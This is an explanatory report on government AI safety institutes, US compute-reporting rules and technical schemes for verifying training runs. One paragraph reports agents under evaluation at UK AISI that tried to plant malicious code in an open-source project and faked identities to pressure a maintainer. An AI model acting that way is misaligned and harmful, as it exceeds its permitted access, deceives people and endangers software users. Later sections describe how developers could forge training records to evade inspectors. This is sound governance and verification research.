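# AI Safety Institutes, International Cooperation and the Sharing of Data on Compute and Training Runs

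## What AI safety institutes do and what can be recorded about a training run

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. According to the Japanese institute (J-AISI, 2026), the international network that links these bodies had ten members by July 2026: the US, the UK, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. Much of the institutes' work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

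Not every institute has "safety" in its name, and the names change. The British body has been the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026, and that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

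Building frontier models also takes a very large amount of computing, which lawmakers and researchers have sought information about since 2023. If a government knows who owns large numbers of AI chips and what they run on them, then even before an institute has a finished model to test, the government might be able to tell whether a developer has followed a rule about training.

### The work of an institute

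The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the largest of the institutes. Its stated mission is to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". Its staff test leading models before and after public release. They examine how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards resist misuse, whether it behaves as its makers intended, and how well it can carry out AI research or copy itself without help. Companies give the institute access to models before release by agreement.

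In such tests, evaluators often deliberately reduce a model's safeguards and give it tools or access to the open internet, because ordinary conditions can hide its capabilities. These looser conditions can also be dangerous. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at UK AISI took unauthorized actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. UK AISI had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. UK AISI's own team found and disclosed the behavior.

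Safety institutes can test some models without permission because the developers publish the model files for anyone to download. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Research and guidance take up much of the remaining time. UK AISI pays for outside research with more than £15 million in grants and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. J-AISI released an evaluation tool of its own in September 2025, along with guides to data quality, incident response and red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. CAISI's recent output, as NIST lists it, includes practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from AI help. The draft is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. (NIST, the National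 Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency of the US Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

Institutes also work with their foreign counterparts through technical workshops, joint tests and meetings of directors, but they are parts of governments and have national aims. CAISI's remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes representing American interests abroad and guarding against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

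### An evaluator, a standards body, a coordinator and a regulator

Four of the bodies differ enough in their main function to need separate labels.

- **UK AISI is a technical evaluator.** It employs specialists who run tests themselves, and it reports what they find to ministers and allied governments.
- **CAISI is a standards body.** It writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, though it also leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers.
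- **J-AISI is a coordinating body.** It brings together 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations, most of them research institutes, and carries out studies under the direction of the government.
- **The EU AI Office is a regulator.** It sits inside the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

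Regulatory power is unusual among these institutes. Wählisch points out that an institute of the British type can find a dangerous capability and still have no power to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. It also depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, so it could lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh verdict. In the European Union, by contrast, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must notify the European Commission of those models, evaluate them and report serious incidents.

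However, legal powers do not guarantee a large staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office's unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and providers are waiting to see whether the Office will request information routinely or only in exceptional cases. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the EU AI Office at about 60 people, CAISI at about 60, UK AISI at about 200 and J-AISI itself at about 30. J-AISI's counts of the other institutes are rough, but the British figure is consistent with the "100+ technical staff" that UK AISI reports, since UK AISI also employs people in policy and operations. UK AISI also has a larger budget than CAISI, at £66 million a year. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million, about an eighth as much.

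J-AISI reports difficulties that are relevant to any plan to exchange sensitive data. It calls itself a "virtual organization" whose participating bodies have different information-management policies, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. In December 2025, the Japanese government decided to roughly double J-AISI's staff and have it carry out technical evaluations of models, which would bring it closer to the British type.

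### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. AI chips are processors that can do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A compute cluster is a group of many AI chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one task. A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, which engineers split into short pieces called tokens, often a word or part of a word.

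Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Any training or inference job is a workload. The same chips can often run both kinds, and a cluster may switch between them from one week to the next or run both at once on different racks. This makes it hard to work out what the chips in a building are doing just from knowing they are there.

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, one from the model and one from the hardware.

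The estimate from the model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training software then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computing, or another 4 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. The formula fits this stage less well because much of the computing goes into producing the answers.

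The estimate from the hardware is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work for the run. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and because when parts fail, engineers have to restart the run from a saved copy.

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022), does 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second at 40% utilization. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over two weeks and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. Laws in Europe and the United States use these two numbers as thresholds for duties on developers.

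The formula for the model gives the same total for, say, 400 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens, or for a trillion parameters and a little over 10 trillion tokens. An outsider who knew both the model's design and the hardware's use could compare the two estimates. A large gap would need explaining, but the cause might be innocent, such as a failed attempt that the developer abandoned halfway.

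These are estimates, and their inputs are open to dispute. The 90-day run in the example comes to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP if utilization is 30% instead of 40%, and 7.8 × 10^25 if it is 50%. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Totals also depend on what counts as part of the run, which no measurement can settle. A developer might leave out abandoned attempts, or the computing that an older model used to write training text for the new one. Without counting rules set in advance, two honest companies could report quite different totals for similar work.

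### Cluster data, run data and model data

A company or government could share three kinds of information, and the reasons for keeping each kind secret differ.

Cluster data describes the hardware: where it is, how many chips it has, how much power it draws and who owns it. An outsider can use this to calculate the most computation the owner could have done. The cluster in the example could deliver about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for one run well above 10^26 or four 90-day runs of the size above, but the owner could also have used the chips all year to serve users and trained nothing. Companies guard these figures because competitors could infer expansion plans from them, and because an exact location helps a thief or saboteur. A state may also want secrecy because the cluster serves its military or intelligence agencies, or contains chips that another country's export controls were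 supposed to keep out. But 20,000 H100s need about 28 megawatts, assuming roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling, and both the building and a grid connection of that size are difficult to conceal.

Run data records when a training run started, how long it lasted, how much compute it used and what it was for. It is the most direct evidence of whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold. It is also commercially sensitive, because a rival who learned that a company had begun a run three times the size of its last one would have a fair idea of what was coming and roughly when. Once the finished model is available for comparison, compute figures also show how efficient a company's methods are, which a company that gets good results from little compute may not want to reveal. For a state, the sensitive item is likely to be the run's purpose, especially if the model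 is for military use. Outsiders can see very little of this; for example, a satellite picture of a data center looks the same during training as during inference.

Model data covers what the run produced: the weights, test results, and reports of incidents, such as an agent that escaped its test environment. The weights are the most sensitive item in any of the groups. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Test results are less dangerous to share, but a detailed account of how testers bypassed a safeguard also shows others how to do it. Incident reports can expose a company to lawsuits and embarrassment. Governments may also withhold their own findings. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. But NIST's list includes the draft on uplift and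 an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on August 14, so the stop was either partial or temporary.

Institutes work almost entirely with model data. The tasks that UK AISI, CAISI and J-AISI list for themselves do not include counting chips or auditing training runs. UK AISI comes closest, saying that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". This may include some knowledge of how they train models, but the institute does not specify what it sees. The European Commission could obtain more information than any of these institutes because it has a legal power to request it.

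### Reporting, sharing and verification

Discussions of compute data often conflate reporting, sharing and verification. Reporting means that a developer or cluster owner gives information to an authority. Sharing means that the authority passes it on, for instance to an institute in another country. Verification means checking whether the information is true, using evidence that does not rest solely on the word of the party that supplied it.

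Suppose a developer reports that the 90-day run from the example used 20,000 chips and 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its government shares the report with a foreign institute. If the developer in fact used 40,000 chips, the true total was about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above a threshold of 10^26, but neither government would know. Sending the report to eight more institutes would not reveal the discrepancy unless someone compared it with other evidence, such as the chip maker's sales records, the site's electricity use or the traces the run left on the machines.

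Model testing is further along in this respect, because an institute that runs its own tests does not have to accept a company's claims about what a model can do. But the tests cover only the version the institute was given, and it has to trust or separately verify that the company released the same one. The public has to trust companies even more, since, as Wählisch notes, a company can mention government testing in its own documents without saying what the testers found.

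Who does the checking also matters. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Participating developers are asked to give the government any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu would have federally funded research centers assess the models and leave the final decision with the agencies. That seems a sensible remedy for this case, where all the parties answer to one government. It would not be enough between two governments that distrust each other, because each would want an assessor that the other did not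 control.

Verification can also happen with very little sharing. An inspector accepted by both sides could count the chips at a site and tell the foreign government only that the declared number was correct, without disclosing the number.

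## The first institutes and the US reporting rule, 2023 to January 2025

In one week in late 2023, the British and American governments pressed AI companies for access to their models and data on their compute. On October 27, the British government published a list of safety practices that included telling governments about a training run in advance. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order requiring such reports from the largest American developers. On November 1 and 2, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that governments should help test new models. The testing expanded, but the reporting requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

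### What companies promised at Bletchley

The British list appeared in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Before training, a developer could tell the authorities the maximum compute it planned to use, where that compute was and who provided it. It could also describe the training data, give evidence from smaller models that the full run would not be too dangerous, and send updates during training. The list covers most of the run data described above and some of the cluster data, but officials called it a "potential menu" and wrote that they were not mandating any of it. Before the summit, they asked companies only to publish their safety policies. Seven companies did, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

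About 150 people attended the summit. On the first day, the countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, met to discuss testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement from this session, does not list China as a participant. The governments said they would make sure outside testers examined frontier models before and after release. They also planned to share the results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely.

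The companies' commitments are less clear. The chair's summary records that they would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' decision to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. But the agreement was non-binding, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* notes. The published statement gives no dates, list of models or minimum level of access, so it would be difficult to show that any company had broken the agreement.

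The statement also leaves out compute. Some participants suggested that governments test models early in their training runs, which would require governments to know when a run was under way. The chair listed such testing among the "more ambitious policies" for later meetings.

### Two institutes that relied on consent

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team that ministers had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The paper acknowledged that the institute's work would depend on access to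 companies' systems. It suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary", because competition law and trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell each other directly.

The U.S. Department of Commerce set up the American institute inside NIST. According to the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the institute would develop testing standards, evaluate advanced models and support the department's duties under Biden's new order. It would also work with the British institute from the start. Britain announced that partnership and one with Singapore on the last day of the summit.

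Voluntary access produced a fair amount of testing. The British institute had no statutory powers, but it tested 16 models in its first year, according to Hersey (2024), *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving the American institute access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. But a company can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026, TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had launched a major model without first giving it to the British institute.

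### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023).

The first group covered was developers, meaning any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was broadly a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The company had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how it protected the training process and the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

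The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, whether or not they trained models. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The order set compute thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department defined its own:

- **Most models:** more than 10^26 operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA:** more than 10^23 operations.
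- **Clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in one data center and linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

The networking condition separates AI clusters from ordinary data centers, because chips that train one model together need fast links to exchange results constantly. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because biological models are much smaller than language models and bear directly on biological weapons. The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about three and a half hours.

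The cluster threshold was high for its time. With chips of 10^15 FLOP per second, it works out as:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 10^5 = 100,000 chips

That is five times the size of the example cluster and would need about 140 megawatts. At 40% utilization, it could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 20,000-chip cluster falls well below the threshold, so its owner would not have had to report it. But a developer could use it to perform 10^26 operations in 145 days, and the developer would have had to report that run.

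The order also did not specify which numerical precision owners should use when calculating their chips' speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so on that basis 50,000 would have been enough to reach the threshold.

The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) points out that presidents had used it often, including Donald Trump during the COVID-19 pandemic. The act allows the government to demand information and reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Commerce had delegated this authority to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers US export controls.

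On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. The answers would give the government key information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects, according to *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

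### Who could read the reports

The reports went to BIS, while the US AI Safety Institute was in NIST, a separate part of the same department. Neither section 4.2 nor BIS's later proposed rule to implement it gave the institute a right to see the reports or set up an internal arrangement for sharing them. Such an arrangement would have made sense, since the order tied the red-team reports to NIST's testing guidance and the department had created the institute to support its work under the order. It is not established that the institute's staff ever read a report.

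Foreign bodies were in a much weaker position. BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. Neither the order nor the proposed rule made an exception for allies. The British institute could therefore test an American model by agreement with its developer but had no right to learn how much compute the developer had reported to the US government. The promise at Bletchley to share information between governments covered only the results of evaluations.

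### The proposed rule of September 2024

A single survey could not show what developers were planning from one year to the next. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the general threshold for training runs but changed several other conditions.

| Condition | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
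| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Mainly biological data | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data center | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

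Without the single-site condition, a company could not have avoided reporting by splitting a cluster between neighboring buildings. The higher networking speed requirement, however, excluded clusters with slower links. Some chips can run faster by skipping calculations involving zeros, a feature called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this faster speed, and BIS specified "without sparsity" because it did not want owners to use that figure.

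BIS also settled some of the questions about how to count compute that make figures hard to compare. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations. "Training" would include the main run and later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The definitions did not mention abandoned training runs or the compute an older model uses to generate training data.

Each quarter, a company would notify BIS by email of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing to report in later quarters would have to confirm this seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The questions would have to cover the same subjects as the order's requirements for developers, plus any other information about safety, reliability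 or national security risks. The list of required subjects did not include a cluster's location or computing power, though BIS could have asked about both.

Reporting would have taken companies little time. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies split those hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one person's work.

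Industry worried more about secrecy than about paperwork. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for comments on how to store it and how often to collect it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, notes that companies may object to sharing such data for the commercial and security reasons described earlier, and that compute figures could also give competitors an idea of their costs. Belfield suggests that companies can give the full details to their home government and publish less. This would keep the details from competitors if the government keeps the data secure. But it would also put every large developer's plans in a single store, which would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

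The proposed rule was much weaker on verification. BIS could send back an incomplete notice and ask follow-up questions, but it had no procedure for checking a company's figures against chip sales or electricity use, and no program of site visits, even though the Defense Production Act allows inspections. Belfield suggests comparing a run's length, compute, dataset size and expected capability, which should be roughly consistent with one another. This would catch careless mistakes but not a consistent set of false numbers, since the company would supply all four.

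### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The proposed rule covered US citizens and residents, organizations formed under US law, and individuals located in the country. A foreign company could rent American chips over the internet without being covered. To address this gap, the order separately directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

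A provider would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to send the same information to the provider, which would pass it on to the department. These resellers would also have to check their customers' identities and keep records such as names, payment details and internet addresses.

Under the order's temporary test, a foreign customer's training run triggered a report only if it used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. Such a customer could therefore have trained for 145 days on the 20,000-chip cluster without triggering a report, while an American developer doing the same would have had to declare the run.

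This proposal had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Biden relied on an emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015, according to his message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. The department published a draft rule, which Mobile World Live reported in early 2024.

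The cloud proposal had an advantage over the main reporting rule for verification, because the information would come from the company that supplied the chips. A regulator could have compared it with what the developer reported.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so through Executive Order 14148, which canceled many of Biden's orders at once.

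The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal, so the new administration had no final regulation to repeal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as unfinished that November. BIS still had its survey powers under the Defense Production Act, but no longer had a presidential instruction to use them on AI developers. The cloud rule was also a draft and lost its presidential instruction too, though the emergency powers it relied on did not depend on Biden's order.

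The US institute was created to support the order but continued to operate after the order was revoked. Its agreements with companies were voluntary, and the administration later renamed it and gave it a new mission.

Executive power let the government move quickly. BIS sent its survey 88 days after Biden signed the order, without a vote in Congress, and the Commerce Department could have changed the thresholds as the technology changed. But the next president could end the reporting duty by signing another order. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals one, and a statute would have been harder still.

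This fragility matters more for compute data than for most government surveys. One set of answers soon goes out of date, and a regulator needs several years of reports to notice that a developer's chips and declared runs do not match. A foreign government that wanted to rely on American reports would also have to consider whether they would continue after the next election.

Trump's June 2026 order, which set up the voluntary early access to models mentioned earlier, explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Requirements to disclose training compute have instead come from legislatures, beginning in 2025.

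## The first scheme for checking training runs, 2023

BIS's proposed reporting rule included no procedure for checking companies' figures. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher at Harvard University, had set out a possible method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* in March 2023, seven months before Biden signed his order. Chinchilla is a language model from 2022 whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper asks what a government would need to detect a forbidden training run of roughly that size or larger, even if another government was trying to hide it.

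Shavit gives a high-level design and lists the problems that others would have to solve before anyone could build it. The design assumes that a developer will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Developers and states would have to agree to take part, and refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

### How the scheme works

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the weights. The slice changes with every update. Shavit's scheme uses these slices as evidence because their exact values depend on everything that has happened in the run so far.

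1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies its slice of the weights to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the slice, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the slice can check that it produces that hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash alone. The chip stores the hash where the owner cannot change it.
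2. For each run, the developer keeps a "training transcript". This contains the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and full copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. The developer gives inspectors only hashes of these items.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, read the logged fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.
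4. The developer has to match each fingerprint to a declared run. A computer that both sides trust then repeats a short part of that run to see whether it produces the logged slice. This is called re-execution.

The logging has to happen at random times because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy. Inspectors have to examine the chips physically because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its software protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centers could send the chips to a neutral site.

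Re-execution would happen on a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connections. The developer loads the real data and checkpoints, and the cluster hashes them to confirm that they match what the developer reported. It then starts from one checkpoint, repeats the next updates and compares the result with the logged slice. The inspectors learn only whether the run passed. They can also use the cluster to check that the run followed the rule, which might limit its total compute, its training data or the finished model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

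Developers would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because an inspector cannot tell from a single slice how large the run was. For a large model, each checkpoint can take up terabytes.

### Why inspectors need a register of chips

A random sample is useful only if inspectors draw it from all the chips. A company with 20,000 secret chips could train on those and offer the rest for inspection.

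Shavit proposed recording the owner of every specialized AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so monitors could count each plant's output. They would then follow the chips through packaging and sale, and if any disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspections would also help check the register, since an owner who had secretly resold a chip could not show it to inspectors.

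Shavit's scheme would require far more than Biden's order, which did not track individual chips or cover smaller clusters. Shavit also thought that no government could monitor the supply chain alone and suggested that an international consortium do it.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an undeclared run uses 1% of all registered chips, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. Each chip they pick has a 99% chance of having played no part in the run, so:

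chance of missing the run ≈ 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The total number of chips hardly matters, provided it is much larger than 300. The 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would be 1% of a register of 2 million chips.

If the run uses only 0.1% of the chips, the result is very different:

chance of missing the run ≈ 0.999^300 ≈ 0.74, or 74%

Inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to bring this back down to 5%.

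However, a developer gains little by moving the same run to fewer chips, because the run then takes longer. If it takes one month on 1% of the chips, it takes ten months on 0.1%. Inspectors who examine 300 chips a month would examine 3,000 in that time, and their chance of missing the run would again be about 5%. Shavit calculated that stretching a run to up to 100 times its original length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. The 74% chance of missing a run is therefore mainly a problem when the run is small or finishes before inspectors return.

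The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- **The register is complete.** If half of the run's chips are missing from it, only 0.5% of the registered chips took part, and the chance of missing the run rises to 22%. If all of them are missing, inspectors will never find it.
- **The logs are honest.** Every chip in the run must hold a genuine fingerprint or show signs of tampering. In Shavit's example, chips log a fingerprint once every ten days on average, so about 5% of them would log nothing in a 30-day run. That alone raises the chance of a miss from 4.9% to 5.7%.
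- **The choice is random.** An owner who can predict which chips inspectors will pick can keep those chips out of the run.

Shavit also estimated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The estimates assume H100 chips running at full speed. At realistic utilization, the run would need more chips or more time, which would make it easier to catch.

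| Training compute | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The last row is close to the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. At that size, the number of inspections looks manageable even for a worldwide register. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP on faster future chips, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Detecting a training run as small as Chinchilla's would be impractical in a world with 10 million chips.

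The figures also depend on where inspectors set the limit. A fingerprint from early in a run does not prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises reliable detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. Inspectors could compensate by setting their own limit at half the legal one.

### Proof-of-learning

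Shavit took the idea of re-execution from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for the owner of a stolen model to prove that they had trained it. The owner saves checkpoints and a record of the data used at each step. A checker then repeats a few stretches of training between checkpoints, starting with those where the weights changed most, because a faked record is likely to contain large jumps.

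The checker cannot check a run just by repeating all of it, because chips add up numbers in slightly different orders each time and the rounding differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues measured this effect on small image-recognition models. When they repeated one model's entire training with the same starting weights, data order and settings, the result was about 96% as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. After a single step, the difference was 0.1%. Software settings that remove some of the randomness cut the 96% to 57% for that model, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy. The settings did not reduce the difference for a second, larger model.

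Re-execution therefore works on short stretches and needs a tolerance. A result within the tolerance passes, and a larger difference calls for an investigation.

Shavit's problem is harder than the one Jia and colleagues set out to solve. Their scheme had to guard against a thief who may have the finished model and its training data, but not the saved checkpoints or the order in which the data was used, and who wants to fake a record with less computation than training takes. Shavit's has to guard against a developer hiding a forbidden run, who has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the run. Even the easier problem remains unsolved. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs of learning with little computation, and it leaves a version that resists such attacks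 to future work.

### Checking claims about training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (July 2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to make forgery harder. They wanted to confirm that a model was trained on the data its developer had declared and no other.

Their first tool prevents a developer from choosing a convenient starting point or data order. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of the data would completely change the order, so a developer cannot train on one dataset and then design another to fit the same checkpoints.

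The second tool uses the fact that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. If a developer correctly reports which text came just before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should predict that text unusually well. A checker can test this by running the model on a small sample of the text, without repeating any training.

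The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and then simulated four kinds of false record:

- **Joining two runs.** The record switches from one run to another partway through, which hides the early training of the second. The weights jumped suddenly at the join, and the model showed no memory of the data it had supposedly seen before that point.
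- **Inventing checkpoints.** The developer fills a gap with averages of two real checkpoints. This removed the jump, but the invented checkpoints failed the memory test.
- **Leaving data out.** The developer claims to have used more data than it did. The memory test could tell honest stretches from those missing as little as 5% of their data.
- **Adding secret data.** The memory test missed this entirely, because a checker cannot test text it does not know about. But the added data made the weights change more than usual, which showed the checker where to look, and re-execution then confirmed the mismatch. This worked when the secret data was 50% more web text or just 5% computer code.

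Secret data matters most for a compute limit, because training on 5% more tokens takes about 5% more compute. The method is also weakest at detecting secret data, since a developer can escape detection by adding a modest amount to only a few stretches of training. Combining secret data with omissions can also hide the unusual change in the weights, though the omissions may then show up in the memory test.

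The new tests used only about 1.3% of the original training compute when the checker sampled 1% of the data. Re-executing suspicious stretches of training required additional compute.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments were tiny. By the formula given earlier, the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the compute in the 90-day example. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training frontier models.

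### The limits and Shavit's replies

Because repeated runs can give different results, Shavit proposes re-executing short stretches and allowing a tolerance. This has since become less of a problem for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can reproduce a model's outputs exactly on Nvidia chips without slowing the original system. The operator must record the hardware, weights, software versions and division of work between chips, and the software must avoid one class of operations whose order varies. Training is still harder to check. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in optimized training and instead compares individual updates within a tolerance, though any tolerance leaves some room for careful cheating.

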